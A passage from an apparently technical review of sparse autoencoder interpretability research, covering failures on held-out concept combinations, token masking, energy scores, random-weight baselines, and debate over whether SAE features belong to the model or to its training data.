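The activation (0.3, −0.6) fits the strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6), but it also fits (1, 0.1, 0.7), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. If strengths can't be negative, (0.9, 0, 0.6) has the smallest total of all exact solutions. Sparse coding favors small totals, so it finds the correct strengths, apart from slight shrinkage, even for a combination absent from the training data. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' own small example, sparse coding recovered all three variables, while even SAEs trained with full supervision failed on the held-out combination.

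In the small example the failure came from the encoder, but in the paper's larger simulations it came mostly from the dictionary. These simulations had between 50 and 10,000 variables, again with some combinations held out. With the true dictionary, sparse coding was right about 97% of the time on held-out combinations at every size. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave it a trained SAE's dictionary instead, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the SAE's directions were wrong, and no encoder can make up for that. More training data did not close the gap.

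They also tried learning the dictionary with a classical method that alternates between improving the strengths and the directions. With up to 500 variables, this gave 92% accuracy on held-out combinations, compared with 83% for a probe. With 5,000 variables it failed too, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Language models presumably represent far more than 5,000 concepts, so researchers can't yet learn the right dictionary for them, even if sparse coding would work well with it.

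On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, slightly ahead of a probe on raw activations at 95.6% and a TopK SAE at 94.6%. These tasks used familiar text, because no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural language. The simulations show that new combinations can make an SAE fail, but they do not show that this caused the failures with answerability or in the DeepMind study. They also assume that activations are sums of sparse variables, which Heimersheim and others doubt.

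### Shortcuts learned in training

Narayanaswamy and colleagues blame the training objective. When concepts often occur together, an SAE can learn shortcuts, such as merged latents and absorption, that fail when the concepts occur apart. They propose breaking up these co-occurrences by replacing a random 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, which also changes the activations of the surrounding tokens. They then train the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss.

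The experiments tested masking on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with Matryoshka SAEs of 4,096 latents trained on 500 million tokens. The out-of-distribution text came from eight datasets in Kantamneni and colleagues' evaluation. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With 20 latents active per token, masking raised the mean AUC by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Probes on raw activations were still better in both models.

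Masking also reduced absorption. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, the score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma. But Gemma's score fell slightly with 80 or 160 active latents.

The gains are small, and the paper reports no results for other random seeds, which can change the results of SAE training a good deal. Even if the gains are real, they don't show that shortcuts were the problem, because masking words also gives the SAE more varied activations to learn from, which could help on its own. The gap between the SAE and raw activations remained, so masking either removes few of the shortcuts or doesn't address another cause.

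The masking and compositional explanations may be compatible, since both start from concepts that occur together in the training text. Masking may work partly by showing the SAE some concepts without the ones that usually appear with them. If wrong directions are the main problem, a useful next experiment would test whether masking brings the SAE's learned directions closer to the true ones in a simulation where those are known.

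### More active latents and larger errors

A user who applies an SAE to new text needs a way to tell when it has stopped working, preferably without labeling examples. The number of latents that fire and the SAE's error in reconstructing the activations can both be measured on any text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines how both change as text becomes less familiar.

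One study trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, one character at a time. The stories contain almost no typos, so any typo is unfamiliar to the model. The study then added single-character typos to a growing share of the words. The number of different latents that fired rose almost in proportion, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. Reconstruction error also rose.

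The web-trained and chat-trained SAEs for Qwen in the refusal experiment showed the same pattern with ordinary text. Each had more active latents and larger errors on the kind of text the other was trained on, so the cause can't be that one kind is simply harder to represent.

Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs in one number, which they call the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

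Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training text and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ fires. The second term gives more weight to rare latents. A latent that fires on one example in ten has a weight of ln 9, or 2.2, and one that fires on one in a thousand has a weight of 6.9.

The score changes on unfamiliar text, but not sharply. On stories with typos in half the words, the mean was 568.7, about 8% higher than the 527.9 for the same stories without typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of normal text. A shift of this size is easy to see in the average over a large collection but hard to detect in a single passage. The score also distinguished TinyStories from Shakespeare and modern poetry, which is closer to the changes of source that most users face.

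When 5% of the words in exam questions contained typos, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and again more latents fired. Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents spurious. That is plausible for the small model, whose training data contained no typos. But Llama was trained on a lot of misspelt text, so some of its extra latents may represent the misspellings correctly.

None of this shows that the score can warn a user when labels no longer apply. Suresh and colleagues designed their method not to depend on any single latent being interpretable, so it can't identify which labels to distrust. The score can also stay normal when a label fails. An SAE trained on both web pages and programs would rebuild programs well, but a label for the "stop" latent written from web pages alone would still miss the programming keyword "break". The score could also be abnormal for text full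 of typos even though a label remains accurate.

A high energy score is therefore a good reason to check the labels, but they may still be unreliable when the score is low. The score is also less informative for TopK SAEs, because the number of active latents is fixed and only the reconstruction error and the rarity of the active latents can change. To find out how useful the score is as a warning, researchers would need to measure the precision and recall of individual latents on texts with different energy scores.

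### Ignoring the unfamiliar and recognising the new

On unfamiliar input, a latent for complaints should stay inactive if the text is unrelated to complaints, however strange it is, and should fire on kinds of complaint that were not in the SAE's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested these two properties separately, but they used embeddings of images and review sentences, not a language model's activations as it processes text.

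Zhang and colleagues tested whether latents stay inactive on unfamiliar data by creating artificial points outside the region that the real data occupies. When these points made up a fifth of the test, only 2.2% of them activated every latent in the combination chosen for a concept on images, and 0.6% did on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. Giving the artificial points more weight in choosing the latents, to exclude them more strictly, raised the error on real images from 4.1% to 6.6% for ReLU SAEs and from 1.9% to 4.9% for TopK SAEs. The error on the reviews barely changed, rising from 17.0% to 17.8%.

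These points were probably easy to ignore because they lay in random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Real unfamiliar text is likely to be harder to ignore. For example, a legal letter arguing about a refund is much closer to a complaint in a restaurant review than a random point is.

To test recognition, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on ten classes of images and then on only nine, leaving out the tench, a freshwater fish. Afterwards, they used labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination of latents that best detected the fish. The table gives F1 scores.

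| SAE type | Tench in the training data | Tench left out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the training data, a single TopK latent reached 0.98. Without it, no latent was dedicated to tench, but latents learned from the other classes together detected many of the tench pictures. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it was nearly always right when it fired but missed about two in five tench pictures. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

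Tench was a favourable case because it was the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest, and a simple linear classifier on the original embeddings made almost no errors on it. Even so, the result qualifies the earlier finding that SAEs omit what their training text lacks. When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, someone with examples of the concept can still choose other latents that detect much of it.

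An experiment on an image generator gives similar evidence. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind the dataset toolkit) use SAE latents to make Stable Diffusion forget a concept. They compare which latents fire on prompts with the concept and on matching prompts without it, keep those specific to the concept, and fine-tune the generator to suppress them while leaving the others unchanged. The SAE's training prompts never mentioned the video-game character Mario, but the team found latents for him without retraining the SAE. After fine-tuning, a classifier almost never recognised Mario in the generated images, while other characters and objects remained mostly recognisable.

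The choice of latents seems to matter in this method. In a control experiment on nudity, the number of exposed body parts detected was 582 before fine-tuning, 619 after fine-tuning with seven random latents, and 6 after fine-tuning with seven well-chosen ones. But the SAE's training prompts included nudity. They didn't include Mario, though he is only one example. Stopping a generator from producing Mario is also easier than detecting him, since suppressing broad latents for, say, moustaches and red caps might be enough. The generator could already produce Mario, so the experiment concerns a gap in the SAE's training data, not in the generator's.

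The successes with tench, Mario and answerability within each dataset all depended on using examples of the new material to choose latents. The failures on answerability came when the researchers chose latents on one dataset and applied them to another. A dictionary can therefore be useful on unfamiliar text even though any particular latent is unreliable there, and it helps a great deal if the user can label some of that text.

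Researchers need more labelled text to search for a new latent than to check one they have already chosen. For a chosen latent, 100 examples of the concept are enough to estimate a recall near 80% to within about eight percentage points. If 131,000 latents classified 50 labelled examples at random, the best of them would get about 80% right, so a latent selected in a search needs a further test on examples that were not used in the search.

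## Whether features belong to the model or to the data

A latent that detects a concept accurately can still be a data artefact, a pattern in the text that the language model does not use. Tests of labels and detectors can't show whether a latent is an artefact, because they compare it with the text and don't measure what the model's later layers do with its direction. The reasons to expect artefacts are largely theoretical. Most of the relevant experiments replace part of the system with random numbers and check whether the usual scores fall.

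### Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that SAEs probably find features of the activations, which may differ from the features of the model. Features of the activations compactly describe the numbers at one layer, while features of the model are the variables its own calculations are organised around. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest identifying the model's features by diagramming which features the model computes from which others, then choosing the features that make the whole diagram simplest.

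Their argument has four steps:

1. A layer's activations are the input text after a series of mathematical transformations, so statistical patterns in the text can survive in them.
2. Any large body of text contains far more patterns than a model of limited size could learn to use.
3. An SAE learns only from the activations of one layer, and its loss takes no account of what later layers do with them.
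4. An SAE may therefore spend latents on patterns that the model does not use.

The first three steps are hard to dispute and the fourth follows from them, but it shows only that artefacts can occur. How common they are depends on how many unused patterns persist through the model's layers, and on whether those patterns account for enough of the activations for the autoencoder to learn a latent for them.

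Their first example is a model that computes something from two numbers, x and y. In the data, x and y always fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as unrelated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model computes 2x + y, its activation is (x, y), and nearly all the data sit at three points on the curve y = x², namely (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). An SAE with one latent for x and one for y would match the way the model works, but both latents would have to fire on every input. Three latents that each point at one of the three points would rebuild the data just as well with only one active at a time. For (2, 4), the total firing strength is 4.47 with the latent for that point and 6 with the x and y latents. Sparsity therefore favours the three latents for points on the curve, although the model makes no use of the curve.

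The problem shows up on data off the curve. Given (4, 1), the model correctly computes 9. With one latent active, the SAE reconstructs this activation as (2.5, 2.5), from which the model would compute 7.5.

A dictionary can also be wrong when the model does use the curve. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, one for each short stretch, while the model uses 100 directions, spaced more closely where its task requires precision. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that SAEs for the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer find latents that cover a token's position in the text in short stretches like these.

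### Coloured shapes and unused directions

Their next example has four kinds of object: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Later layers of the model read colour and shape separately. If the model stores each of the two colours and two shapes along its own perpendicular direction, at strength 1, two dictionaries of the same size can rebuild every object perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents active on a red square | Total firing strength |
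|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1.41 |

The composite dictionary is sparser, so an SAE will learn it, and adjusting the sparsity penalty probably won't change that. The same effect produced the "Wikipedia" latent earlier, but here the data contain every combination of colour and shape, so the effect doesn't require an unusual dataset.

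In reply to a commenter, Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that separate latents are sparser than composites when several features of each type are active together. For example, if there are two types with 100 features each, and three of each type are active, separate latents need 200 units with six active, while composites need 10,000 units with nine active. An SAE would then learn separate latents, but this could also be a mistake, because the model might use the composites for some later calculation. Whether sparsity favors composites, as in the first case, or separate latents, as here, does not depend on how the model uses the activations.

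Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, the notes to a song about interpretability research, points out that an SAE's features are not uniquely determined, even with no reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity. For instance, an L1 penalty is the same whether one latent carries a concept or several share it, provided the total strength is the same.

Calculations also leave by-products in the activations. In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the combination of them that gives the answer. The neurons' values also vary in other directions, but nothing later depends on those. An SAE has to reconstruct all this variation, and probably none of its latents will be the direction for x².

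In a larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions. Each function uses ten neurons, many of them shared with other functions. An SAE's latents could then look interpretable because each would fire mainly when the model computes a particular function, but they could still miss the directions that later layers read.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq concludes that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. If he is right, some of what an SAE reconstructs plays no role in the model's later calculations, so better reconstruction is a doubtful goal.

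### Objections in the comments

Several researchers objected in the comments on the post. One accepted the examples as plausible ways to misread a layer but thought they did not justify the title, because a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction and so are a good place to start. Another noted that activations alone can show that colours and shapes combine freely. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this would not show whether the model uses that fact.

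A third commenter argued that a "red square" latent is still useful because it shows that the model represents red and square, and because adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should give the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. In their view, the whole task is to work out the model's features from its later computation, so a method that leaves this to the user has not done the task.

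The commenter has the stronger argument if the aim is to learn which concepts a model represents, because a person can interpret a "red square" latent but usually can't interpret a neuron. The composite dictionary does more harm when the text changes. If red triangles appear, a "red" latent will fire on them, but the composite dictionary has no such latent.

Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that their argument is not conclusive, which is why they put "may be doomed" in the title. Nearly all their examples are invented, and one commenter doubted that such toy examples reveal much about real networks. They also note that the features found depend heavily on the SAE's training data, and the comparisons of corpora in an earlier section confirm this. But the same dependence would arise if every latent matched a real variable of the model and each corpus brought out a different subset of those variables.

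Commenters also proposed experiments that could separate features of the model from features of the data. One is to randomize the model's weights and train a new SAE on it. The randomized model has learnt nothing, so any features the SAE still finds must come from the text or the network's design.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared four sets of weights and added a control with noise as input. The embeddings in the table are the vectors a model assigns to each token before the first layer.

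| Condition | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except for embeddings | Random numbers with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random in the same way | Random in the same way |
| Step 0 | Pythia's weights before any training | Before any training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

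For each condition, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream using 100 million tokens from RedPajama, with 32 latents active per token. A check with a billion tokens gave similar results. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and score the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random weights, and often far lower for the control. Loss recovered could not be compared, because a model with random weights predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

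One simple explanation for the high scores is that even a random embedding gives the word "bank" the same vector every time it appears. Random layers then tend to move that vector to a similar place each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" will score well. The noise control removes this regularity by giving "bank" a different vector each time it appears.

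Heap and colleagues show why a random matrix preserves such structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions plus a little noise, $x = Dz + \epsilon$, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

This is again a sum of directions with the same sparse strengths z, but the directions are now the columns of WD instead of D. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments random networks also seemed to preserve this structure, and sometimes made their inputs easier to rebuild from few latents. The researchers do not establish how much each effect contributes in transformers.

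They did find a difference in what the latents fired on. For each latent, they took its strongest passages and computed the share $p_t$ of the total firing strength that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

is 0 if the latent fires only on "bank" and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it fires equally on eight different tokens. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The trained models' latents therefore seem to become more abstract with depth, which the label scores failed to reveal. But a high entropy is not good in itself, since the noise control had a consistently high one.

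Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random weights. According to Heap and colleagues, label scores in Bricken and colleagues' study separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the wider gap Heap's team saw in their own small models. They also cite a 2024 study of board-game models, in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input. By contrast, a knight fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) may not be rare, and no single input token represents it.

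The experiment shows that a high average label score is not evidence that an SAE has found anything a model learnt. It does not show that the latents of trained models are artefacts, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that they are. A trained model presumably uses the fact that the current word is "bank", so a latent for that word could match one of the model's variables exactly, even though an SAE trained on a random model would also have produced such a latent.

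### How many known features an SAE recovers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The SAEs matched this setup, with 3,200 latents and 20 active on average. A feature's recovery score is its highest cosine similarity with any latent's decoder direction.

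In one version, every feature was equally common. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

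Almost all the features that SAEs recovered were among the most common, as the frequency argument predicts. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE that finds only those can explain about half the variance. Its other latents can increase the explained variance without matching any feature.

Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be harder in real models, where features occur together in complicated ways. But their artificial activations are unusually crowded, because random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B, the main real model they studied. The figure of 7% to 9% is therefore a poor estimate for SAEs in use. It still proves that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

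### SAEs with random parts

The same team also trained SAEs on real activations with some of their parts held at random values. Each baseline restricts either the encoder or the decoder:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so the SAE learns only when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, which can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
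- The frozen encoder scores each latent along a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had learnt meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should do much better than these. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Causal editing |
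|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, measured by detection with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 and the ordinary one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this relies on choosing the best baseline for each test. Of the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder does best on interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder on probing. Trained SAEs also kept a small lead in most cases. In 30 comparisons across two language models, they did significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on causal editing.

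Two properties of the soft-frozen SAE make the interpretability result less surprising. First, its encoder is trained in the ordinary way, and a label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. Second, its decoder is not very random. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can still align with a real feature much more closely than a random direction would.

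Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of coming within the 0.8 limit of any given feature, but this does not rule out a partial match. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a feature. With that limit, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports their conclusion better.

The frozen encoder is a fairer test of labels. Each of its latents fires when an activation lies far enough along a random direction, yet about 30% of them had interpretability scores above 0.7. Similarly, the top sentences for random directions in BERT had clear patterns. Most frozen-encoder latents scored lower, however, so training the encoder does appear to make a difference compared with this baseline.

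Causal editing is the most relevant test because it involves the model's output. Researchers copy some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma, both ordinary SAEs and baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their agreement there means very little. At the middle layer, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73, well above 0.5. But the test first learns from examples which latents to copy, and with tens of thousands of latents it can probably assemble a good edit from directions that mean little individually.

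Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. This may be one reason SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents.

A baseline with random weights in the language model shows what the scores would be if the model had learnt nothing, while one with random parts in the SAE shows what they would be if the SAE had learnt less about a fully trained model. A latent could pass both comparisons easily and still be a composite such as "red square", since a composite is a non-random pattern in what the model represents.

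### Methods that use the model's computation

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review whose authors include Bushnaq and Heimersheim, note that SAEs break down the inputs and outputs of a model's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. They also call it undesirable that latents depend on the training text, because researchers had hoped SAEs would find the basic units of a model's computation. Several methods bring in more of that computation, though text still plays a part in each:

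| Method | What it takes from the model | What still depends on text |
|---|---|---|
| Causal test | Changes in output when researchers alter a latent | The prompts used for the test |
| Transcoder | What a layer produces from its input | The latents it learns |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | The latents it learns |
| End-to-end SAE | The model's final output | The latents it learns |
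| Weight decomposition | The weights | At least the meaning given to each part |

The simplest causal test is to strengthen or remove a latent and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same on a wide range of prompts, the model probably does not use the latent on text of that kind. A change is weaker evidence that the model does use it, as the "Wikipedia" latent showed. In the model that computes 2x + y, strengthening the curve latent for (2, 4) by 1 likewise raises the output by about 1.8. One commenter on the post thought that steering a model with a latent was roughly enough to show that the model uses it. The reply was that such a test can't distinguish a true feature from a direction merely close to one.

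A more specific test can sometimes distinguish composites from their parts. Suppose a model outputs 0 for a blue circle, 2 for a red circle, 3 for a blue square and 5 for a red square. Red adds 2 and square adds 3 in every case, so a separate "red square" variable isn't needed to explain these outputs. If the output for a red square were 9, the extra 4 would suggest that the model responds to the combination as well as to each part. Researchers have to know which combinations to test, and the result applies only to the outputs they measure.

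Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they learn to predict a later activation instead of rebuilding the one they receive, so their latents must help reproduce what the model computes between the two activations. Crosscoders can rebuild activations from many layers at once. Neither method necessarily removes artefacts. A commenter described a layer that only rotates its input, turning (2, 4) into (−4, 2). A transcoder can predict this output perfectly with a single latent for that point of the curve, which fires on (2, 4) and adds the rotated direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that standard transcoders and crosscoders share this problem and the one with coloured shapes, but think these methods are a step in the right direction.

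An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output when its reconstruction replaces the original activation, so training does not push it to represent variation that doesn't affect the output. For the model that computes 2x + y, one latent along (2, 1) is enough. The SAE reconstructs (2, 4) as (3.2, 1.6), which is a poor copy but gives the correct output of 8. It also gives the correct output of 9 for (4, 1), the off-curve point where the ordinary SAE failed.

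This removes the unused curve but not the composite shapes, because four composite latents rebuild the activations perfectly and so preserve the output. The loss is also an average over the training text, so the SAE can still omit concepts that are rare there.

Another way to look for features is to use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each entry of the activation changed slightly. For the neurons that compute x², a commenter found that the gradient points along the direction that the next layer reads, while an ordinary analysis of the activations did not reveal that direction. That example has only one output and every gradient points the same way, but in a language model gradients vary with the text and the output chosen. One participant in the discussion said that gradient-based methods had been hard to train.

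Weight decomposition starts from the model's weights, which stay the same whatever text the model reads. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe it as splitting the weights into parts that are as simple as possible by some measure, without first splitting activations into features. They said in 2025 that Apollo Research was working on it. The approach comes closest to what Heimersheim wanted, which was features that someone could recognise without the full dataset. It may still need text, depending on how simplicity is measured. For example, a measure that counts how many parts the model uses on a typical input requires choosing typical inputs.

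Even if researchers could decompose a model without using any text, they would not know what its parts mean. One commenter on the post observed that someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still could not tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. To learn what the parts mean, researchers would have to run the model on examples and describe what they saw. If they used only web pages, their descriptions could be as incomplete as the label for the "stop" latent.
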